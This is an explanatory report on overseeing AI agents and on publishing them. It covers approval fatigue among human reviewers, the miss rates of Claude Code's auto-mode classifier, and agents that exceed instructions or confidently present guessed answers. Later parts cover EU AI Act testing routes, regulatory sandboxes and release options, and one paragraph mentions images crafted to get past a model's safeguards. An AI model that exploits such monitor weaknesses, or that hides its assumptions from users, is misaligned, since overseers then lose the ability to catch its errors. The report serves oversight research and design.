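A reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers would stop about 3 of the 20 dangerous actions, a tired reviewer would stop 1, and the classifier would stop about 18.

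The classifier would also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which the company measured on 10,000 real actions with an earlier version. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 80 of the 19,980 harmless requests. Someone reading only the blocked requests would still find a dangerous one in roughly every five or six, compared with one in every thousand among all requests.

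In the revised arrangement, the researchers between them review only 12 finished scripts a day, for five minutes each. They would need more than four days to reach 50 reviews, so the 5% figure probably doesn't apply. But nobody has measured a catch rate for this kind of review, and a subtly wrong script may be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. The researchers would have to plant flawed scripts themselves to measure their catch rate.

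### Giving reviewers better information

A single prompt may not contain the information a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the only evidence of the problem is several steps earlier.

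They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
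| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with more information were better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones. They stopped more malicious requests but also refused more harmless ones, so refusing more readily could by itself explain the extra malicious requests they stopped. The standard signal-detection measure d′ adjusts for how readily reviewers refuse, and a person who guesses scores 0. Calculated from the totals in the table, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last screen.

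Most of that gain came from the extra information. The difference between the last two screens is uncertain, since the adjusted interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The last screen also didn't help when the danger depended on several intermediate steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of those two screens.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of malicious requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. However, reviewing was their only task, and each made just 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habit would matter more when violations are rare. False alarms would also be harder to tolerate then. At the volunteers' false-alarm rate of 14.2%, a reviewer facing 20,000 requests would refuse about 2,800 harmless ones.

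More information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows the user a record of its steps. In one task, 12 participants used it to compare aquarium ticket prices, and 10 got the wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

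The team then tried other ways to present the record. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% when they saw a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who missed an error often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a fairly direct form of automation bias, since they could see the evidence and trusted the agent anyway. In a final study of an improved screen, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. Each of these studies had only 12 participants.

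Errors are hard to catch late in a run partly because they start early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, so the percentages are approximate. These results suggest that a laboratory reviewer should see contradictory evidence, such as an unexplained change in the number of measurements, along with the finished script.

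### How much review a reliability target requires

A group could instead start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 patient cases. Each system stated its confidence, and cases below a chosen threshold went to a clinician. The overall reliability is:

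(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy)

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% correct answers, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

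But Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time and did not measure their accuracy. On that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%, and every system needed more than nine in ten cases reviewed to reach a target of 85%. Sonnet 5 would still meet the 76% target if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would need them to be right 89% of the time. The 13.6% figure comes from testers clicking through prompts and does not carry over to clinicians checking patient records, but it does show that guessing reviewers' accuracy is risky.

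The formula also assumes that accuracy stays fixed no matter how many cases the reviewer sees. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request. In that model, safety is greatest when the agent sends only some of its actions for review, because reviewing routine actions uses up attention needed to catch a dangerous one. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

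### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they most need to intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", through both tiredness during a session and a gradual loss of skill over months or years. The evidence for tiredness is fairly good, since the fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions. The evidence they cite for lost skill is less direct, consisting of developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs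 from approving an agent's actions, and none of the approval studies described here followed reviewers long enough to measure a loss of skill.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, and a tired user who accepts any confident summary rewards the agent for writing more of them. The laboratory could reduce this risk by using approvals as training data only while its reviewers are doing well on planted scripts.

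Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several remedies together. Support for them varies:

| Remedy | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Good as a way to measure attention, as in Anthropic's study. Whether it also improves attention is unclear. |
| Enforce breaks and rotate reviewers | Plausible, because catch rates fell during sessions. Anthropic did not test whether a break restores them. |
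| Add friction, such as recording a view before seeing the agent's | Some support from earlier research on over-reliance, though users may dislike it. |
| Review related actions as a batch, with better displays | Mixed. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found mainly faster review. |
| Practise the work without AI | Sensible if skills do fade, but the support is indirect. |
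| Separate reviewers from people who benefit from approval | Mostly a matter of incentives, with no direct test in these studies. |

Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when a reviewer's judgement is poor, because they don't rely on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but people could still adapt. Approval rates can't show whether they have. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier article and 97% in August, which could mean that users had grown careless or that Claude Code was making fewer bad requests.

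### Replacing the reviewer or redesigning the task

Anthropic has largely chosen to replace human approval with software. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since release 2.1.283. Companies also rely on software to screen the agents they use for their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that staff read about 50 of them, or around one in a million of all transcripts. At this volume, people can't realistically approve every action.

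The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier version first applied a quick filter, which missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude Code had exceeded its instructions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A second, slower check cut the false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as having the user's consent. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

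Outside researchers got much less favourable results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich wrote 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by default without running the classifier. The test used an early 2026 version, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Even so, the 89% result on clearly dangerous commands is weak evidence of performance on requests where the user's intention is unclear.

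Classifiers may also share the blind spots of the agents they check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that models trained on similar data make correlated errors and rate their own output more favourably. It recommends auditing AI reviewers to measure how good they are, and planted errors would work for this too.

Redesigning the reviewer's task has had mixed results. Yan let some participants write rules in advance that allowed each type of action, forbade it, or required a prompt asking for their approval. They chose the prompt for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked less than people who reviewed each action individually, but felt just as much in control.

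Approving a whole plan seems more promising than approving each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision about a plan, and others that let the user edit an action before approving it. Claude Code users already push back on plans far more often than on commands. But reviewers can't tell from a plan what the agent will do if something goes wrong halfway through, so individual actions still need some kind of check.

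Whether software or a person should review an action depends on what has to be judged, and software is better at the repetitive part. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. When it could block actions, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs. The researchers suggest leaving cases where the monitor lacks evidence to people. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar division of work, which an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode was available. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. At the laboratory's original volume, that would leave a person about 20 requests a day.

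For the six researchers, a classifier would be most useful on the 150 daily actions they now only log. They read ten of these, but a classifier could screen all of them before they happen. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly stop an action about three times a week. It should be able to block actions but not approve scripts. Releasing a blocked action should require two people, since the studies suggest that one person will often let it through.

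The researchers would still review the 12 scripts, because Anthropic did not design its classifier to make the scientific judgement of whether a measurement is an error or a discovery. They would also need to change their planned notice, which says that a human must approve each action. That stopped being true when they cut the requests from 200 to 12. The notice could accurately say, "A person approves every script before it leaves the sandbox", and they could publish their measured catch rate beside it.

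## Testing outside the laboratory under a regulator

Planted errors test how well the six researchers review scripts, but not how well the agent works with people outside the group. Suppose a hospital asks the researchers to adapt the agent to plan nurses' shifts. They can use old rotas to check whether the agent adds up hours correctly, but not to find out what happens when three nurses call in sick or a tired ward manager approves a bad rota.

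The group can't run that trial under Article 2(8), which exempts testing before first use but not testing in real-world conditions. Wernick and Meding explain that real-world testing means testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The two lawful routes for a high-risk system are real-world testing under Article 60 and a regulatory sandbox under Articles 57 to 59. Under Article 3(57), a trial that meets the conditions of either route does not count as putting the system into service, so the group can run it before completing the paperwork for a finished product.

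### Real-world testing under Article 60

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, a group that wants to test a high-risk system has to take these steps:

1. **Write a testing plan.** It describes the aims, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring of the trial.
2. **Get approval.** The group sends the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the trial will happen. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, but only where national law provides for tacit approval. Elsewhere the group has to wait for an authorisation.
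3. **Register the trial.** Most trials go into an EU database under a unique number.
4. **Sign an agreement with the user.** The university and the hospital set out who is responsible for what.
5. **Obtain informed consent.** Participants learn the purpose and length of the trial, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and that they may refuse. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted.
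6. **Supervise the trial.** Both the university and the hospital need qualified overseers, and they must be able to disregard or reverse anything the system decides.
7. **Report problems and results.** After a serious incident, the group must fix the problem at once or suspend the trial. It also tells the authority how the trial ended.

A trial may last up to six months. The group can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The trial still needs any ethics review that national law requires, and the group is liable for damage the trial causes.

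The second step is the weakest protection in the list. Where national law provides for tacit approval, Article 60 treats a request as approved if the regulator doesn't answer it, whereas the researchers' own approval system refuses unanswered requests. An understaffed authority could therefore approve a trial without anyone there reading the application.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, but the main duties for high-risk scheduling systems start only in December 2027. Read literally, the Act gives a hospital that simply adopts such a system before then fewer duties than one that tests it carefully. A group might be tempted to skip the trial and call the first six months ordinary use. The nurses would then lose the consent form, the time limit and the right to have a decision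 reversed.

### Entering a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox involves the authority much more closely. The authority must consider any provider who meets its published criteria, and it has three months to decide on an application. The university and the hospital could apply together. Entry is normally free for small companies, but the Act does not guarantee free entry for universities.

The group and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan with aims, conditions and a timetable. If the project includes a real-world trial, they also agree on specific safeguards for it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that amended the Act, makes the testing plan part of the sandbox plan, so the group needs only one. It also involves the data protection authority whenever a project uses personal data.

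During the project, the authority gives guidance and can suspend testing if the group can't reduce a serious risk. Afterwards it writes an exit report on what the group did and learned. Under Article 57(7), a provider can use this report as evidence when it seeks approval for the finished system, and assessors must take it into account favourably. The report does not certify that the system complies.

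Article 57(12) protects participants from administrative fines under the AI Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. For other laws, such as the GDPR, the protection applies only if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the project and gave guidance on it. Participants remain liable for harm to others. If a faulty rota leaves a ward without a qualified nurse and a patient is injured, the university may avoid a fine, but the patient can still sue it.

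| | Article 60 | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | 30 days where silence counts as approval, otherwise until the authority decides | Up to three months |
| Length | Six months, plus six | Depends on the project |
| Protection from fines | None specified | Yes, for breaches despite good-faith cooperation |
| Liability for harm | Remains | Remains |
| At the end | The group reports the outcome | The authority writes an exit report |

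Unlike Article 60, Article 59 allows a group in a sandbox to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, provided that the system serves a substantial public interest such as better health care. The group must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be sufficient, keep the personal data in an isolated environment, and delete it afterwards.

The group also may not use the data in any way that leads to decisions about the people concerned. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls this condition particularly challenging. It nearly rules out staff scheduling, because a rota is a set of decisions about named people. The group could use old payroll records to develop the scheduler, but not to assign shifts.

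### How many sandboxes are running

Every EU member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2027, either alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was a year earlier, and most governments were far from meeting it. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five other countries were setting one up, and sixteen had not announced any plans. More may have opened since then.

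The European Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. A university that builds on a company's model would probably have to apply to a national sandbox.

### Utah, France and Singapore

The EU's sandboxes suspend fines but leave the rules in force, while Utah's AI Lab can suspend the rules as well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a participant up to two years of relief, which may include exemptions from state law, lower maximum penalties, or time to correct a breach before any penalty applies. The office chooses who gets relief and supervises the pilots. Its exemptions cover only Utah law, so a company could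 still face claims under federal law or in California.

France and Singapore mostly offer advice. The French data protection authority, CNIL, picks a theme each year and helps a handful of projects comply with existing law. In Singapore, a government agency and its non-profit subsidiary work with developers and outside testers on common ways to evaluate generative AI. A company would probably learn more from CNIL about a rule it doesn't understand, but would find Utah's scheme more attractive if it wanted relief from the rule.

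### What the evidence measures

Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation about ten years ago, and most of the evidence on their results still comes from finance. Marcelin summarises studies suggesting that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased venture investment in financial technology. Both results benefit companies, but neither measures safety. Investors may back a firm because a regulator has admitted it, whether or not its product serves customers well.

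The investment figures also need a careful comparison group, because regulators choose participants, often for how developed their technology is, and such firms might have raised more money anyway. According to a World Bank report on financial technology, sandboxes can help both regulators and companies, but extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

For AI, the visible results so far are mostly guidance and legislation. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience for the compliance guidelines it published in December 2025. CNIL worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers, then recommended filters for sensitive terms and standard prompts that ask users for as little personal data as possible. Utah's first project, on mental health, led to a state law on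 chatbots.

This work is useful, and the French recommendations could well prevent some harm. But it doesn't show whether systems that go through a sandbox cause fewer injuries or less discrimination than those that don't. Researchers would have to follow both groups for years after launch to find out, and 12 systems would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

### Supervised learning or selective relief?

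Supporters think sandboxes give small companies answers they could not afford from a law firm and show officials how an open-ended duty such as "human oversight" works in a real product. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which collects views from a Brussels workshop and other experts, adds that sandboxes can reveal where laws conflict. One pilot that brought together telecommunications, data protection and innovation authorities was valuable mainly because it revealed such conflicts.

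Critics worry that a sandbox gives chosen companies an easier path than their competitors. This objection is strongest in Utah, where a participant may be exempt from a rule that binds everyone else. It is weaker in the EU, where participants are protected only from fines. Even there, a company might enter with a model it trained on unlawfully collected data and hope that the authority will overlook this. The CybeRights Center note states that a sandbox must not shield such violations.

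Thin supervision seems the more serious problem in Europe. The Act requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources, but Marcelin warns that resources could still vary widely and that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. The Act arguably makes this worse because taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect in all the others, so a lenient authority could influence what reaches hospitals across the Union.

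One contributor to the workshop note also rejects the comparison with a laboratory, since a sandbox project usually has no hypothesis and no method that others could repeat. The contributor would rather have officials with enough expertise, time and independence to investigate each project properly, which is a sensible priority. It would be a good sign if an authority published its failures and had stopped at least one project, because a sandbox in which every participant succeeds is probably not testing much.

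### The hospital rota

The researchers first need to know whether their scheduler is high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler that uses only contracted hours and qualifications might fall outside it. The group would then need neither route, though the GDPR and the hospital's ethics rules would still apply. A scheduler that learns who tends to call in sick on Mondays would almost certainly be high-risk. Useful schedulers tend to gain such features over time, so the group should plan for theirs to be high-risk.

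The group can start in the laboratory by having the agent rebuild last year's rotas from records without names. For the live trial, Article 60 is probably a better route than a sandbox. The group has a clear question, a willing hospital and no product to sell, so a sandbox exit report would be of limited use. Approval may also come sooner under Article 60, and the country may not have a sandbox yet.

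The hardest part is getting the nurses' consent. If the ward has 40 nurses and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95^40, or about 13%. So the group should expect refusals and design the test to allow for them. The ward manager could manually set the shifts of nurses who refuse, then let the agent plan the rest.

Nurses may also feel unable to refuse their employer, and the manager will know who refused. Someone from outside the ward should collect the answers, and the researchers should check each month that nurses who refused are not working more night shifts than their colleagues. National law or a collective agreement may protect workers more strongly than the Act does, so the hospital should talk to the nurses' union before the group submits its plan.

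The agent should only produce drafts. Nobody can undo a night shift after a nurse has worked it, so the manager needs to approve each rota before publication, and a rota made by hand should be ready as a replacement. The group could test the manager the way it tests its own reviewers, by planting drafts that can't be published, such as one that gives a nurse a late shift followed by an early one.

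Six months on one ward would provide little evidence. If each rota covers four weeks, the ward will produce about six. Even if all six are safe, the true rate of unsafe rotas could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean sandbox runs. A full year would lower that upper limit to about 21%. Running four wards for six months would lower it to about 12%, if their rotas fail independently, but would expose four times as many patients to any fault the rotas share. The group could start with one ward and add the others only after the first two rotas have gone well.

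A sandbox would suit the group better if it planned to turn the scheduler into a product, or if it needed old staff records it could not anonymise. It might also help if too many nurses refused consent, because the consent rules in Article 61 apply to trials outside a sandbox. But an authority would have good reason to require consent anyway, and the group should not choose a sandbox in the hope of avoiding it.

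Article 60 does not allow the hospital to keep the agent when the trial ends, though it may well want to. The group must also have a procedure for withdrawing the system promptly if it has to end the trial after a serious incident. If the ward keeps using the agent to plan real shifts, the university will have put it into service, and from December 2027 the university could be subject to all the duties for a high-risk system.

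## Choosing what to publish

The hospital trial could take a year, but the data-cleaning agent is ready to publish now. The six researchers planned to post the paper, the code and the fine-tuned weights together. They could instead post much less at first and add files later.

### Six ways to publish

| Release | What others can check | What others can misuse | Can the group withdraw it? | Do the sandbox and approval still apply? |
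|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Whether the figures look plausible | The knowledge that it works | No | Yes |
| Design in a paper | The method, by rebuilding it | The method, with some effort | No | Only to the group's own copy |
| Hosted demo | How it handles their inputs | The service, within its limits | Yes | Yes, if the group can staff it |
| Access for vetted researchers | Logs and some internals as well | The same, but by fewer people | Yes | Yes |
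| Gated weights | Almost everything about the model | The whole model | Not the copies | Only if each recipient keeps them |
| Open code and weights | Everything released | Everything released | Not the copies | Only if each user chooses to |

The options are listed roughly from the most control to the least. The paper fits this order badly. It contains nothing executable, yet the group can never take it back, whereas the group could switch off a demo in a minute.

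Even bare results show other laboratories what is possible. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anson Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory shows that something can be done, others put serious effort into doing it too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies had their own within months. Yet bare results let honest readers check very little. If the six researchers report only that they caught 15 of 20 planted scripts, nobody outside the team can tell whether those scripts were easy to catch.

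A paper that explains the design lets readers test the claims by rebuilding the agent. Rebuilding can be quick even when the paper gives few details. Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But a rebuilt agent has an approval step only if the person rebuilding it adds one.

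A hosted demo keeps the approval step on the group's server, but someone has to approve each script. If 50 visitors a day each ask for one script and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take more than four hours a day, about three times the group's present load of 80 minutes. The group could avoid most of this work by limiting the demo to sample data and keeping every script inside the sandbox.

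Visitors can also copy a hosted model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process loosely called distillation. Ho estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, takes about 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Collecting that many at a rate of fifty 1,000-token scripts a day would take more than 200 years. Copying one narrow skill would probably take far fewer tokens, so a daily limit for each visitor is still sensible.

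Vetted researchers can do more if the group lets them read logs, plant their own faulty scripts or inspect parts of the model, but their work still depends on the host. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that nobody can replicate findings on a hosted model after the developer retires that version. A group that chooses hosting should promise to keep one unchanged version running for a stated period, which is hard to do on a three-year grant.

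If the group publishes the weights, researchers can work without depending on it, but so can anyone else who has them. Whether the sandbox and the approval step stay in place then depends on each recipient.

### When an upload counts as placing on the market

A paper only describes an AI system, so it should not count as supplying one under the EU's AI Act, but an upload or a demo might. Wernick and Meding argue that posting code or weights on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face could place a system on the market, a step that the research exemption in Article 2(6) doesn't mention. If uploading isn't part of the research itself, the exemption may not protect it.

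Wernick and Meding rely on the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as systematic inquiry aimed at contributing to knowledge. Someone can finish such an inquiry without uploading anything. That seems a narrow view of science, since other people need the materials to check the result, and Wernick and Meding acknowledge that major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models. Still, the argument is plausible enough that a university's lawyers would have to take it seriously.

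Wernick and Meding consider three replies. One is that EU law protects the freedom of science, so the Act's silence about publication shouldn't count against researchers. They answer that the legislators protected science by writing specific exemptions, which don't cover everything researchers do.

Another reply is that the Act regulates products, and research isn't one. Much of the Act does resemble product safety law, but it also protects people's fundamental rights, which a research system can affect as much as a commercial one.

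The best reply is that placing a model on the market requires "commercial activity", and a university posting a model is not engaged in one. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on how regularly someone supplies goods, what the goods are, and what the supplier intends. A non-profit body can meet this test, but a charity or hobbyist who only supplies something occasionally does not. Wernick and Meding respond that the Act lists public bodies among possible providers and exempts only non-professional use, so professional work may be enough.

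Their response shows that a university can be a provider, but not that every upload is commercial. A single set of weights posted with a paper looks much like an occasional supply. A laboratory that updates a popular model every month with a company's sponsorship would have a weaker case that its uploads are non-commercial.

A demo could carry more legal risk than a file of weights, because a model combined with a user interface counts as an AI system, and the high-risk duties apply to systems. By hosting the agent, the group would keep more practical control but might take on more duties. Separate transparency rules cover systems that interact with people. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, providers must make clear that such a system is AI unless this is obvious, and the Commission's guidelines add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting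 for.

If an upload does count as placing on the market, the consequences depend on what the group uploaded. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million, but software that cleans measurements isn't high-risk. The group also probably doesn't become the provider of a general-purpose model. Mayer Brown gives the indicative threshold as 10^23 computing operations in training. Training uses roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes:

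6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^18 operations

That is about 1/20,000 of the threshold, which comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, another law firm's summary.

### Why the open-source exception may not help

Article 2(12) exempts systems released under an open-source licence, but not if they are high-risk, as Wernick and Meding point out. They add that many files on GitHub don't have such a licence. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". In that case, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must notify the Commission and keep the model safe and secure.

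Mayer Brown describes a free and open-source licence as one that allows access, use and distribution. A licence that permits use only for research probably doesn't qualify, because it restricts use. A research-only group therefore has to choose between limiting what people may do with its agent and relying on the open-source exception. The exception would exempt the data-cleaning agent from very little, so giving it up is a small loss.

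### Five recommendations for a research-only notice

Wernick and Meding want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation that protects the freedom to publish. They suggest that researchers could label their uploads "pre-compliant research publications", with a safeguard against companies using the label to avoid their duties. Until something like this exists, they recommend that researchers:

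1. publish only the model, not a complete system
2. state that they are sharing it solely for scientific research
3. state that it is not intended for high-risk purposes
4. allow access and use only for research
5. make anyone who downloads it agree that any other use is a significant change of intended purpose, which may make that person the provider

The first recommendation relies on the high-risk duties applying to systems rather than models. The last is based on Article 25, under which someone who repurposes another provider's system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

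Wernick and Meding caution that the effect of such contract terms on a provider's liability needs more study, that the approach suits general-purpose models poorly, and that nobody should use it to avoid duties for a future product. It also fails if the model poses obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Their first recommendation has another drawback, which they don't discuss. In the laboratory agent, the code around the model contains the approval step and the sandbox settings. If the group published only the weights, it would reduce its legal risk by leaving out the parts that make the agent safer. Recipients would have to build their own approval step, and many wouldn't bother.

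That might be a reasonable trade-off for a system that could be high-risk. It makes little sense for the data-cleaning agent, which would have no high-risk duties even as a complete system. The group should supply the approval code with the weights and follow the other four recommendations. The fourth, which limits access to researchers, also rules out an ordinary public download.

### Making every document agree with the notice

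A notice carries little weight if the group's other documents contradict it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the overall presentation "effectively provides for or promotes such uses".

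This is narrower than the law firm's reading on Mondaq, which focused on realistic use. The draft's general chapter distinguishes intended use from misuse that a provider can foresee but doesn't intend. A clear exclusion, repeated in every document, should therefore give the provider some protection even if a stranger later ignores it. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

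For academics, the problem is more likely to be in the paper than in the notice, because papers often end by listing wider applications. If the six researchers write that their agent "could also sort job applications", they are promoting a high-risk use in the same document that excludes it. Promotional material counts too, so conference slides, example files and the university's press release can create the same problem. One of the researchers should read all of these together before publication and remove anything that contradicts the notice.

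The group can't solve the problem this way for its hospital scheduler, because a paper about planning nurses' shifts presents the system as a tool for that purpose, even with the notice. Since the group is already planning on the assumption that the scheduler is high-risk, it should publish the trial's results without the software.

### Should some designs stay unpublished?

Some people think that no notice or licence is enough for certain research, and that governments should stop its publication. The strictest proposal here is a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a new international agency would classify five kinds of research as either controlled, meaning monitored, or banned:

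- better methods for creating the most advanced models
- training methods that are spread across many sites or suited to ordinary computers
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or efficient chip designs

*If Anyone Builds It* proposes requiring countries to prevent anyone from publishing, teaching or funding banned research. Under its Article IX, each country would create penalties and a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The agency could interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations, and monitor where former AI researchers live and work.

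An agent that cleans measurements with an existing model would probably not be restricted. But a small university group that found a cheaper way to train agents on ordinary computers could be restricted, even if its own system were modest. The proposal has good reason to cover designs as well as weights, because a published method can help anyone with enough computers.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether US law would allow similar controls. They consider requiring government approval before a company releases a model, and classifying dangerous research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. Their main historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who reportedly led other scientists in withholding nuclear results from publication around 1940. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured this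 wrongly and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

Szilard's case shows that withholding one result can matter a great deal. Withholding worked partly because the German measurement happened to be wrong and because few laboratories could do the experiment. By contrast, hundreds of groups may be able to try a new way to train an agent, and one of them probably will eventually.

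The legal obstacles in the United States are also serious. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers algorithms but not weights. Classifying research would be a "classic prior restraint", which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government could therefore stop a group from posting its weights more easily than it could stop the group from publishing a paper explaining how to make them.

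### What people do with open models

Miller and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for openness. They chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, and searched a large collection of scholarly articles for titles or abstracts that mentioned them. They reviewed about 550 papers and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They then reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and found 137 that used one.

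Researchers used the closed models almost entirely for prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs. The open models supported seven other kinds of work:

| Use | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a particular task | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% |
| Compressing it to run on less hardware | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued training on general data | 8% |
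| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

A paper could involve several uses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Some companies' services allow limited fine-tuning and examination, but the other five uses require the weights.

Some of this work directly improves safety. In one study, researchers with access to a model's internals made images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. One of the images got past the model's safeguards. A group that never releases its weights may not learn about weaknesses like these until someone exploits them.

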